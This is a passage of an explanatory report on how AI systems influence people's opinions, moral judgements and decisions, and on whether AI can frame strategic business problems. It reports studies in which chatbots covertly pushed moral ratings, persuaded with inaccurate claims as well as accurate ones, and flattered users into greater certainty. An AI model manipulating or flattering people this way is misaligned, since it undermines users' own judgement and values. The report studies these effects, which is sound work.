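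These AI answers appeared in 7 countries in 2024 and in 229 a year later. In the United States, the share of queries that produced one rose from 42% to 67%. Across all countries in 2025, 60% of questions produced an AI answer, compared with 12% of searches for a particular website. For queries about Covid, the share rose from 1% to 66%. Aral and colleagues attribute the Covid increase to a change of American policy under President Trump. That is possible, but the share was measured only twice, a year apart, so we can't tell when it rose or why.

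The AI answers were less varied than ordinary search results in every category of query. They also linked less often to little-visited websites and more often to sources with low credibility ratings. People also seem less likely to look further once they have an answer. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew analysis in which users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

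Someone deciding whether to move her mother into a care home may therefore see one summary of the considerations where she used to see ten pages by people who disagreed. Like a missing column in the city's table, this could narrow what she weighs. The audit recorded what appeared on the screen but did not track anyone's decisions.

### How far AI can move people's opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on what happens when an AI system tries to change someone's mind. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The chats typically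 lasted 14 minutes.

The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans they faced, including 56 elite debaters who had picked the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than that. The debaters were still less persuasive after being coached with the AI that had beaten them, but its advantage over them disappeared when it had to write at a human's speed and length.

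The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it delivers. At full speed, it made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which conversations contained more inaccurate claims. False information therefore seems to have worked about as well as the true information Brandt and Railton had in mind, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that more information will bring people closer to what they would want if they were fully informed.

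The fourth experiment looked at behaviour. After a chat, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked about Save the Children got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on how much they gave. The team preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, though that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

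### From opinions to values

Learning about a policy's effects can change a person's mind about it without changing her goals. Two other experiments come closer to testing whether values change.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor work. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change the rating. The chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five. Ratings moved 0.5 to 1.25 points in the chatbot's direction, and the changes were still present two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one that talked about other things.

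The study is small, and its title overstates what it measured. Participants judged the same acts differently, which doesn't show that they adopted new values. Their views on how much punishment people deserved changed much less consistently. Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, some of the change could also come from the tendency of extreme ratings to be less extreme the second time. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this out.

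In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested chatbots that were not trying to persuade anyone. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas and then fill in a questionnaire about their own values. Of these participants, 150 discussed the second of three dilemmas with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to help them reason without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma.

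Compared with people who only read, those who used any of the three chatbots shifted their priorities towards personal interests and away from social ones. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, mainly because they gave more importance to things such as achievement, while their concern for other people hardly fell. The difference had disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI. The conversations took several minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time may explain part of the effect.

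| Study | What it measured | Straight afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Agreement with a policy, from 0 to 100 | Up 12.9 points | Up 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Gift to charity from a £1 bonus | Up 21.3 pence | No detectable effect after about 4.5 months |
| Teng and colleagues | Verdicts on particular acts, from 1 to 9 | Moved 0.5 to 1.25 points | Still present after 2 weeks |
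| Rahman and colleagues | Priority of personal over social values | Up 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations | No detectable effect by the next task |

The last two results can both be true because Teng and colleagues asked about the same acts again, while Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma. People can remember a verdict about a manager and his relative without applying any general lesson to the next case.

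None of these experiments shows that AI has changed anyone's lasting goals, but they don't rule it out. The conversations were short, and none of the experiments tested what happens when people talk to a chatbot every day, as many now do. Rahman and colleagues mention an earlier half-hour exercise, designed to shift people's values, that still had an effect four weeks later. Even a shift that fades by the next task can matter if the person makes a decision before it fades, such as accepting a job that requires moving to another city.

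### Asking the machine for the verdict

The researchers chose what people would discuss in the experiments, but elsewhere people bring their own dilemmas to chatbots. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own chatbot, reports that about 6% of conversations asked what the user should do in their personal life. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) examined WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and reports a clash of values in about a quarter of the opening messages that asked for personal advice.

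Some users want a language model to decide a question for them rather than help them think it through. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how people treat language models as all-knowing authorities on personal questions, such as whether a relationship is right for them. In 68,000 messages from public collections, this use grew between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users.

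The largest study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and another version of Claude rated the conversations, so these too are largely a company's figures about its own product. Among other things, the researchers looked for users handing moral judgements to the AI, which could let its values replace theirs. In the severe form, a user does this systematically, for instance by telling Claude that he trusts only its ethical guidance. This happened in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations.

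The milder forms are more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In many of the conversations that raised concerns about value judgements, users asked whether they were in the wrong, or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude gave a firm verdict, which the users rarely disputed.

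Sharma and colleagues found that some users sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They found no case in which a user's value judgement had demonstrably stopped reflecting his own values. But their method could detect such a case only if the user noticed the change and said so in the same conversation, so it would miss someone who had adopted a chatbot's view of his marriage without realising it.

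There is also evidence that people do not accept advice uncritically. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly. Asking for a verdict also does not always mean giving up the decision. People have long asked friends and priests what to do, and have sometimes realized what they wanted because they disliked the answer.

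### When a system learns preferences it has helped to shape

An AI system that learns what people want from their choices has a further problem if it has already influenced those choices. Suppose an hour of free time is worth *w* euros to a worker, and his assistant advises him as if it were worth *r* euros. After each conversation, his value moves a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's, and the assistant's moves a fraction β of the way towards his:

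*w*′ = *w* + α(*r* − *w*)

*r*′ = *r* + β(*w* − *r*)

Say he starts at 40 euros and the assistant at 20, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.3. After one conversation they are at 38 and 26, and after two at 36.8 and 29.6. They eventually agree on 35. From then on, the assistant predicts his choices perfectly and would pass a test of its accuracy, even though it has lowered his value by 5 euros.

Now suppose that he also drifts a little way back towards 40 between conversations. The two values can then settle only at 40, because anywhere else he would keep drifting back and the assistant would keep following. So in this simple model, a distortion lasts only if people do not return to their earlier values. Rahman and colleagues found that experimental effects faded, which is reassuring, though nobody knows whether they would still fade with years of daily use.

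The model also assumes that the assistant tries to match the worker's values. Companies often train their systems on approval instead, and people can approve of answers that do them no good. In user feedback that Sharma and colleagues analysed, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?* describes experiments with more than 2,400 people, who judged flattering chatbots more trustworthy and were more likely to want their advice again. Those who talked to the flattering chatbots also became surer that they were right, and HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) adds that they became less willing to apologise. If a company trained its next model on such ratings, the model would flatter users more and make them surer of themselves.

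Companies can train models to flatter users less. Anthropic reports that one of its newer models flattered users about half as often as the previous one in conversations about relationships, although it cannot say how much of the improvement came from training designed for that purpose. Such training addresses one known fault, but *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a wider feedback loop, in which AI guides people's decisions, those decisions affect collective outcomes, and the outcomes affect future AI systems.

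The assistant has no neutral way to break the loop. If it goes by the worker's original 40 euros, it ignores anything he has learned since, and he may have learned that he enjoys his work. If it goes by his current 35, it treats its own influence as his wish. Choosing between the two means deciding which version of him has authority, the question Rosati raised about full-information theories.

### Helping people work out what they want

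The same abilities can help people with their goals. An assistant can ask the man who wants to be a good father what he means by it, and remind him of what he said last month. In online discussions quoted in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), several people said talking to an AI system had helped them step back from their first emotional reaction and think more carefully about an ethical question. Others doubted that AI should have any part in shaping moral or religious beliefs.

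Rahman and colleagues describe two systems that researchers have built for this purpose. Reflecti-Mate asks people questions about a personal decision without giving advice, and ProberBot questions investors about their reasoning. AI systems have also helped groups deliberate, which raises the question of whose wishes count. But leaving out advice does not make a system neutral. The chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' own experiment were also instructed not to recommend anything, and people's priorities still shifted for a while.

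A person who says that her goals are clearer after talking to a chatbot may have discovered what she cares about, or she may have absorbed what the chatbot emphasised. One conversation is not enough to tell which, but asking her again some weeks later, without the chatbot and with different wording, would help.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a tool that showed people how they used AI. Cheng and colleagues invited 52 people to donate their chatbot histories, about 140,000 messages in all, and used a language model to identify when participants had treated the AI as an oracle. Participants had often been unaware of how much they did this, and they expressed dissatisfaction with the habit when they saw the analysis. Their dissatisfaction doesn't show that they went on to change it.

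## Why do some researchers expect AI to take over the framing of problems?

In nearly all the conversations described so far, a person decided what to ask. Felipe Csaszar thinks AI can take on much of that work too, because the reasons people find it hard to frame problems do not apply to machines.

Csaszar, who studies business strategy, sees three mental operations in it: representation, search and aggregation (combining several people's judgements into one decision). In a debate he and colleagues published in March 2026, he argued that human limits hold back all three and that AI relaxes those limits. He calls this "unbounding rationality", a play on "bounded rationality", Herbert Simon's term for decision-making with limited time, memory and attention.

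### How AI relaxes human limits

One such limit is working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. In his Thriving on Overload interview, Csaszar cited a 1950s psychology paper that put the limit at seven items, give or take two. He thinks this is why business frameworks are so small. Porter's framework has five forces, and the grids consultants often draw have four boxes.

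A language model can take many more variables into account than a person can. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim imagined a system that builds its own framework. It would collect the concepts from every published strategy paper, apply them to every existing analyst report, and keep the ones that predicted how well firms did. They described their ideas about the future as conjectures.

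Adding variables can also make a framework worse. Suppose a chain has 40 shops and describes each by 40 features. A formula with a separate weight for each feature can usually reproduce last year's sales exactly, including chance variation, and still be useless for predicting sales at a new shop. Statisticians call this overfitting. Csaszar also points out that managers have to explain a strategy to the people who carry it out. He therefore expects future frameworks to have more than five factors, but far fewer than a million.

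People also find it hard to give up a representation they are used to. Managers who have seen their business one way for 20 years need a lot of persuading to see it differently, whereas a language model can switch with a new prompt, as with the bank re-imagined as a spa. Suppose a town library is losing visitors. The librarian can ask a model to treat the library as a shop with falling sales, then as a school with falling attendance, then as a park people no longer walk through. The shop frame draws attention to stock and opening hours, the school frame to courses, and the park frame to seating and the entrance.

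In that example the librarian still thought of the three frames. She could instead ask the model to suggest 50 frames and pick the best. The model would then do most of the framing, although she would have to tell it what "best" means or accept whatever it assumed.

For aggregation, Csaszar suggests a "virtual board of directors", in which a model plays several experts. One AI agent could propose a plan, another could criticize it, and others could simulate competitors and customers, repeating the process until the plan improved. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim tried a simple version with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They described a business school that planned to spend a billion-dollar gift on a new focus on technology, and asked for objections. The model produced 15, including the risk that a curriculum built around current technology would soon be out of date. Because the model has no career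 to protect, it can raise objections that a junior manager might keep from the chief executive.

The members of such a board may all share the same blind spots, because one model plays them all. James Evans of the University of Chicago, who took part in the 2026 debate, is more optimistic about diversity inside a single model. He reports that some models trained only to reach correct answers began to produce arguments between different points of view as they reasoned, and did so more on harder problems.

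### More computation against hand-built structure

The computer scientist Richard Sutton makes a broader argument that also suggests AI could take over framing. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use increasing computation eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. For example, many researchers tried to give chess programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Built-in knowledge helped at first, but then progress levelled off, and the breakthroughs came from scaling up search and learning.

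Porter's Five Forces is built-in human knowledge of this kind. If strategy follows Sutton's pattern, systems that learn their own representations will overtake systems that use a framework like Porter's. Csaszar also draws on the history of computer chess, where a program that evaluates positions only roughly can play superbly if it examines enough of them. He expects AI to search through millions of combinations of business models and markets in a similar way.

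But researchers had a clear measure of success in all of Sutton's examples, such as whether a chess program won or a transcript matched what the speaker said. His history is a good reason to expect machines to become better at framing problems whose results people can score. It is a much weaker reason to expect this for problems where people disagree about how to score the results.

### Is most innovation recombination?

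Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School argued in the 2026 debate that most innovation combines existing knowledge in new ways, and that AI can do this faster and on a larger scale. Even the Wright brothers built on 30 years of aviation research and failed attempts. Lakhani was answering critics such as Teppo Felin, a strategy professor at the University of Utah, who object that a system trained on the past cannot produce a truly new way of seeing a problem. He replied that human innovators rarely do so either.

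Charles Merrill's idea fits this account, because brokerages and grocery chains both existed before he combined them. But a thousand ideas make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, and most of these combinations are worthless. A machine can list them all, but a person or an AI then has to recognise the few that deserve attention. If Lakhani is right, AI can generate new frames, and the hard part becomes choosing between them.

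Lakhani also thinks critics compare AI with an ideal strategist who does not exist. Real executives rely on rules of thumb and incomplete information, and even trained experts make many mistakes. In a German study from his laboratory, experienced dentists missed about half the cavities they were looking for. So AI can be useful without judging frames perfectly, as long as it judges them better than the people who now choose them, or helps those people choose better.

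### Why strategy would need a score

Csaszar argues that AI can do strategy only if people make strategy verifiable, so that somebody can score a decision as good or bad quickly and reliably. A learning system needs these scores because it improves by making changes that raise them. Every chess game ends with a result, but a company that enters a new market may wait years to learn how the decision turned out, and it will never see what would have happened if it had stayed out.

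He wants researchers to build three kinds of test:

- prediction tasks, such as forecasting how share prices will react to a company's announcement
- comparisons in which experts rate plans by AI systems and by people
- tests of the qualities that people would want in a chief executive, such as causal reasoning and attitude to risk.

Prediction tasks come closest to having a result as clear as that of a chess game. Expert ratings measure what experts like, which may not be what works. Nobody can judge whether an attitude to risk is correct without first deciding how much risk the company should take.

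The notation from the start of the report helps to show how far scoring could go. A representation *R* fixes the options *A* and the prediction *f*. Let *a*(*R*) be the option that looks best under *R*, and *o*(*a*(*R*)) what actually happens if the company chooses it. The criterion *u* can then score the representation itself:

score(*R*) = *u*(*o*(*a*(*R*)))

Choosing a frame becomes another search, this time among possible frames. Merrill wanted profit, so in principle he could have run his brokerage first as a chain store, then as a private club, and kept whichever frame made more money. But he had only one firm and one chance, which is why Csaszar wants to use prediction tasks and realistic simulations in place of experience.

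This works only while *u* stays the same. A score based on total homes and hectares could not show whether the housing officer was right to add low-rent homes to the city's table. An AI system could therefore learn from a good enough score which frames serve a criterion, but not which criterion to use.

### Business plans for somebody else's problem

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim tested in 2024 whether a language model could write business plans that appeal to investors. They randomly selected ten complete, English-language applications from a set of 309 sent to a European startup accelerator, a programme that gives new companies money and advice. The accelerator had accepted five and rejected five. Each applicant had described a problem, a solution, the market and a plan for reaching customers. The researchers gave each problem description to GPT-3.5, now an old model, and asked it to write the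 rest.

They then recruited 250 Americans with experience of investing in young companies. Each read ten plans and was randomly shown either the entrepreneur's version or the model's. The plans had no author labels, and the researchers had used a language model to correct the entrepreneurs' spelling and grammar.

The investors rated the model's plans 0.14 standard deviations higher on average than the entrepreneurs', which is a small difference. They recommended accepting 57% of the entrepreneurs' plans and about 62% of the model's. The model's plans were rated 0.29 standard deviations higher for the five applications that the accelerator had rejected, and the same as the entrepreneurs' for the five it had accepted.

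The investors risked no money and nobody built the companies, so the experiment measured how appealing the plans were. The ratings were still somewhat informative, because the investors preferred the entrepreneurs' plans that the accelerator had accepted to those it had rejected.

The entrepreneurs had stated every problem, and the way a problem is stated can largely determine which solutions are considered. Suppose an applicant writes that restaurants waste food because they cannot predict how many customers will come. That statement points toward a forecasting product and away from smaller portions or a change in the law. GPT-3.5 found good solutions to the problems as stated, but the experiment did not test whether it could have framed them better.

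In a companion study, the researchers tested whether a model would judge plans as investors do. They used 138 plans from a business school's startup competition, which 137 investors had scored on ten criteria such as the team, the finances and the market. The model filled in the same scoring form, and its overall scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the investors' average scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

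Individual investors agreed with each other much less, at 0.25 on a related measure. Csaszar said in the Thriving on Overload interview that an entrepreneur who wants to predict an investor's opinion should therefore ask a model rather than another investor. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the model was compared with an average of about four investors per plan, and averaging removes some of their individual quirks. A rough calculation puts the model's agreement with a single investor at about 0.34, which still supports his advice, but by a modest margin. The model was also reproducing investors' opinions using the competition's criteria, and agreement among investors, or between them and a model, doesn't show that those opinions are correct.

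### Predicting which ventures will raise money

The venture tournament mentioned in the first section used real outcomes instead of opinions. For *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public helps fund new products. All the projects had started after the models' training data ended, and the researchers published the predictions before the results were known, so neither the models nor the people could have looked up the answers.

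Nineteen language models compared every pair of the 30 projects twice and predicted which would raise more money. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons. Three investors with business-school training ranked all the projects on paper while the researchers watched by video. The researchers measured how closely each ranking matched the true order, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and guessing scores about 0.

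| Who made the ranking | Match with the true order |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro combined with the best investor | 0.67 |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 |
| The 346 managers together | 0.19 |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 |

Gemini put 79% of the pairs in the right order. The best investor managed 67%, a little better than the three in five that the University of Michigan reported. With only 30 projects, Gemini's lead over the best investor could still be luck, as it falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.063). Its lead over the managers easily meets that standard. Gemini was also the best of 19 models, and luck often accounts for part of the top score in a field that large. In a second round, with 26 other projects and no human participants, Gemini and the GPT-5 models were again among the best, though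 the models' scores were slightly lower.

The managers did much better by another measure. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, while the best investor's five raised only 50%. Several models scored between 83% and 89%, so the managers were about as good as the best AI systems. The managers had muddled the order of the mediocre projects but spotted most of the big successes. Whether people did badly or well in this tournament therefore depends partly on the measure.

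Csaszar and colleagues call the combined ranking's lower score an "augmentation trap". When a machine is much more accurate than a person, adding the person's judgement can make the answer worse, although people tend to assume it will help.

Averaging a model's forecast with a less accurate person's can make the forecast worse, even when the person has useful information. Suppose the model's errors have a variance, or average squared size, of 1, and the person's errors have a variance of 4. If their errors are unrelated, the plain average of their forecasts has an error variance of (1 + 4) / 4 = 1.25, which is worse than the model alone. But if the model gets 80% of the weight and the person 20%, the variance is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, which is better. The tournament combined rankings with simple averaging and voting rules, which did not give extra weight to the more accurate forecaster.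 The result is therefore a reason not to add human opinions carelessly, but it does not show that the investor knew nothing useful that Gemini had missed.

The tournament also gives little support to the idea of a virtual board. All the models combined did worse than Gemini alone. The only combination that beat Gemini paired it with a small GPT-5 model and reached 0.77, a gain that could easily be chance. Most of the GPT-5 models ranked the projects very similarly, so each extra one added little new information. But the models did not discuss the projects with each other, and a panel whose members argue might still do better.

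Csaszar and colleagues chose the tournament's question and measured success by money raised. They also had GPT-5 summarise each project under headings they had chosen, such as the problem, the solution and the key features, so people and models saw the projects framed in the same way. They suggest that in settings like this, people may contribute most by framing the right questions beforehand and acting on the forecasts afterwards.

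### A system built to guide strategists

AI could also help people reason about a problem, which is closer to framing than prediction is. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this called Aristotle, whose ten AI assistants guide a manager through stating a problem, developing a theory of how to create value, and testing the theory. The experiment used a simpler version with three assistants: one that directs each request to the right place, one that suggests theories, and one that explains and advises. This version left out the two assistants that help formulate the problem.

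In December 2024, 976 managers recruited online each wrote a plan for a profitable technology company that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. They were then randomly assigned to revise it with Aristotle, with the general model GPT-4o in an ordinary chat window, or without AI. Aristotle also ran on GPT-4o, so the two AI conditions differed in the structure around the model. Two experts rated every plan from 1 to 5 before and after revision, without knowing which condition it came from.

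| Compared with managers who had no AI | General AI | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rating of the plan, from 1 to 5 | Up 0.26 | No clear change |
| Experts' estimate of the chance of success | Up 6.2 percentage points | No clear change |
| Managers' own estimate of the chance of success | Up 1.7 percentage points (borderline) | Up 3.3 percentage points |

On average, general AI improved the plans, while Aristotle only made managers more optimistic about them. Sutton would probably not be surprised that Aristotle's hand-built structure added nothing on average. But this did not test his argument, because neither condition used a more powerful model than the other.

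For the 184 managers with at least ten years of managerial experience, however, Aristotle raised the expert ratings of their plans by 0.42 points, while general AI had no clear effect. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that experienced managers used Aristotle to check and improve their own ideas. Managers with doctorates more often handed it the whole task, and became much more confident without producing better plans. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers looked at several groups and outcomes, and the gain for experienced managers only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.046). The result needs to be replicated before anyone designs a system around it.

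Managers in all three conditions received a problem that was already defined, and the experts scored novelty, feasibility, and environmental and financial impact using a form from an earlier study. A manager could not earn credit for arguing that the real problem was that farms grow too much food, or that a charity would do more good than a profitable company.

### What a test of framing would look like

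| Experiment | Who stated the problem | Who chose the criterion | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing business plans | Entrepreneurs | The researchers | Wrote the rest of the plan |
| Scoring business plans | Entrepreneurs | The startup competition | Scored each plan |
| Venture tournament | The researchers | The researchers | Predicted which project would raise more |
| Aristotle trial | The researchers | The researchers, using an earlier scoring form | Helped managers revise their plans |

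These experiments show that AI can do much of the work that follows framing, sometimes better than people with relevant experience. They make Csaszar's expectation more plausible, because a system that can evaluate solutions well has part of what it needs to evaluate frames. But no AI system in these experiments decided what the problem was.

Lakhani has proposed that researchers hold strategy competitions between people, people with AI and eventually AI systems alone, inspired by the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments for the prisoner's dilemma game. The organisers could adapt these competitions by giving every team the records of a struggling company without saying what was wrong, letting each team define the problem for itself, and measuring profit in a realistic simulation. This would test the choice of frame directly, although the organisers would still have chosen profit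 as the goal.

Csaszar expects people and AI systems to make strategic decisions together for the foreseeable future, with people overseeing the decisions that are hardest to score. In the Thriving on Overload interview, he predicted that strategists would spend the next 10, 20 or perhaps 30 years working out how to use AI. He compared this with the internet, where most of the technology was in place by the late 1990s but businesses took another decade or two to make full use of it.

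The comparison is about how fast companies adapt, and AI may improve much faster than they do. Csaszar also predicts that people with AI will outperform people alone on tasks with verifiable results. The tournament fits that prediction, since the best investor scored 0.45 alone and 0.67 when combined with Gemini, but Gemini scored even higher alone. On tasks like that one, a company that wants accuracy has little reason to keep a person involved. Csaszar's reason for human oversight is strongest where nobody can yet score the result, so it will weaken if he and his colleagues succeed in making more of strategy verifiable.

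## Why do others expect people to keep framing problems?

Three scholars in the 2026 debate that Csaszar and colleagues published think people will keep framing problems, or at least should. Teppo Felin argues that AI systems lack the kind of reasoning that framing requires. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argues that people refine their goals while they work, so they have to stay involved. Mari Sako, a management scholar at the University of Oxford, argues that framing takes professional judgement.

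Three claims are easy to confuse here: that AI systems cannot frame problems well now, that they never will be able to, and that people should not leave framing to them. Tests of today's models can show how well AI frames problems now. A success would also disprove the second claim, but a failure would not prove it, because a later model might succeed. Tests of ability cannot settle whether people should leave framing to AI.

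### A language model in 1633

Felin makes the boldest claim, that AI cannot do strategy at all. His first argument is that a language model learns patterns from existing texts, while a strategist imagines a possible future and works out what would cause it.

He illustrates this with a thought experiment he developed with Matthias Holweg of the University of Oxford. In it, a language model is trained on all the scientific text available in 1633, when the Inquisition tried Galileo for defending the view that the Earth goes round the Sun. Felin says the model would call this view "delusional and wrong", because that was the prevailing view in its training texts. It could summarise the orthodox view fluently, but it would have no way to develop or evaluate a new theory.

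The example is less clear than it looks, because the texts available by 1633 included Copernicus's book of 1543, Kepler's work on planetary orbits and Galileo's own *Dialogue*, published the year before. A model trained on them could presumably argue for a moving Earth if asked to argue as Galileo did. Its default answer would reflect the most common view, not everything it could produce. A harder test would be whether a model trained only on texts from before 1543 could come up with the idea, though even Copernicus cited ancient writers who thought that the Earth moved.

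Most educated people in 1633 would also have said that Galileo was wrong. If the fair comparison for AI is a fallible human expert, as Karim Lakhani argues, then AI should be compared with a typical expert of 1633 rather than with Galileo.

Csaszar replies that people, too, learn only from past experience. But Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that people can believe something the existing data do not support, then use their theory to choose experiments that produce new data. Their example is heavier-than-air flight. In 1901, the Wright brothers' glider produced much less lift than the published figures predicted, so they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small model wings. The Wrights built on earlier research, as Lakhani says, but they also had to replace some of its data.

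This is a better argument than the one about Galileo, but it is about what a system can do in the world as well as how it thinks. A model that only reads cannot test a wing, but an agent that can run simulations or control laboratory equipment can collect new data. Researchers can then find out whether it chooses useful experiments.

### What models trained on old texts have shown

Researchers have built real versions of Felin's imaginary model, though with later cutoff dates. They have to train these models from scratch because telling a modern model to act as if it knew nothing after a certain year does not reliably remove what it knows (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about similar models for Polish, gives the sizes of two peers of the English-language projects, and *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a third. Parameters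 are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are words or parts of words.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Latest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several versions, from 1913 to 1946 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 |

Felin cites Ranke-4B as a test of his thought experiment and says that such models cannot reason about new problems or the future. But his essay doesn't report anyone testing Ranke-4B on a new problem. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who made Ranke-4B, present such models in *History LLMs* as a way of giving the past a voice.

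Levine and colleagues tested how well talkie anticipates the future by measuring the model's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Surprise equals −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that a model gives to a piece of text, so text with a probability of one in eight has a surprise of 3 bits. Adjusted for length, talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

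*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) found a similar rise in tests with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, while a modern model's surprise was about the same for events from every period. These results show that the old-text models have less information about what came after their cutoffs, but not that they are worse at looking ahead than people, who in 1930 did not foresee much of the 1960s either. A fair test would compare the models' predictions with forecasts people made at the time.

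Computer programming gives a more direct test of whether a model can go beyond its training texts. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on text from before 1931 a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. The models solved some of the problems when they had 100 attempts at each. In one case, talkie saw a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing only a plus sign to a minus sign.

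All the correct programs were either one line long or small changes to the examples, and models trained on the web did far better. Still, the model's training data ended in 1930, before Python existed. Felin says that a model has "no way whatsoever" of going beyond the views in its training data. This result is modest, but it suggests that the claim is too strong.

Old-text models are also poor evidence that AI could never frame problems, because they are small and much of their training text is damaged. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%. An apparent success can also mislead if later text has slipped into the training data. This happened with talkie, which can produce a few facts about the Second World War and the founding of the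 United Nations.

### Could a model have discovered relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test, which is whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues raise the question but did not test it. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions a recent attempt, Machina Mirabilis, and suggests also giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws to discover. If AI found those laws but still produced no great new theory of our own world, the remaining theories might be too complicated or too hard to test.

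*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) proposes a similar test for special relativity, with a cutoff of 1905. According to the paper, critics expect AI to fail because they think language models recombine what they have learned, whereas Einstein had to abandon the accepted ideas of space and time.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) contrasts this objection with the view that discovery is a kind of compression, in which scientists look for the shortest description of their observations. Newton's laws, for example, describe both falling apples and orbiting moons in a few lines. If discovery were only compression, a powerful enough model with enough data should be able to find what scientists find. But Tom Zahavy, whose argument the paper reports, points out that there was no decisive conflict between Newton's physics and the data when Einstein began work on general relativity. Zahavy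 also argues that language models use the words of physics without the bodily experience that gives those words meaning. Such experience may explain how Einstein got his idea, but that does not show there is no other way to reach it.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a language model can recognise a new way of seeing a problem when shown one, which is easier than coming up with one. The model read about five episodes and, for each, chose which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence. In one episode, distant exploding stars looked dimmer than expected, and the two explanations were dark energy and grey dust blocking the light. The model was right 87% of the time when the descriptions used the usual names, but only 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when they used meaningless names instead.

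The model seems to have mostly remembered how the story ended. Without meaningful names, relativity was the only episode it still got right every time, because the formula is recognisable whatever its symbols are called. But the researchers had constructed two of the five episodes themselves, and the model's score on those also fell, from 83% to 25%. Meaningful names may therefore help a model reason as well as remember.

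This is the most direct evidence here that a language model has trouble with reframing, but it comes from one 20-billion-parameter model, released in 2025 and much weaker than the best models of 2026. It supports the claim that models of that kind can't yet reframe problems well, but it is little evidence about whether AI ever will.

### New answers to old questions

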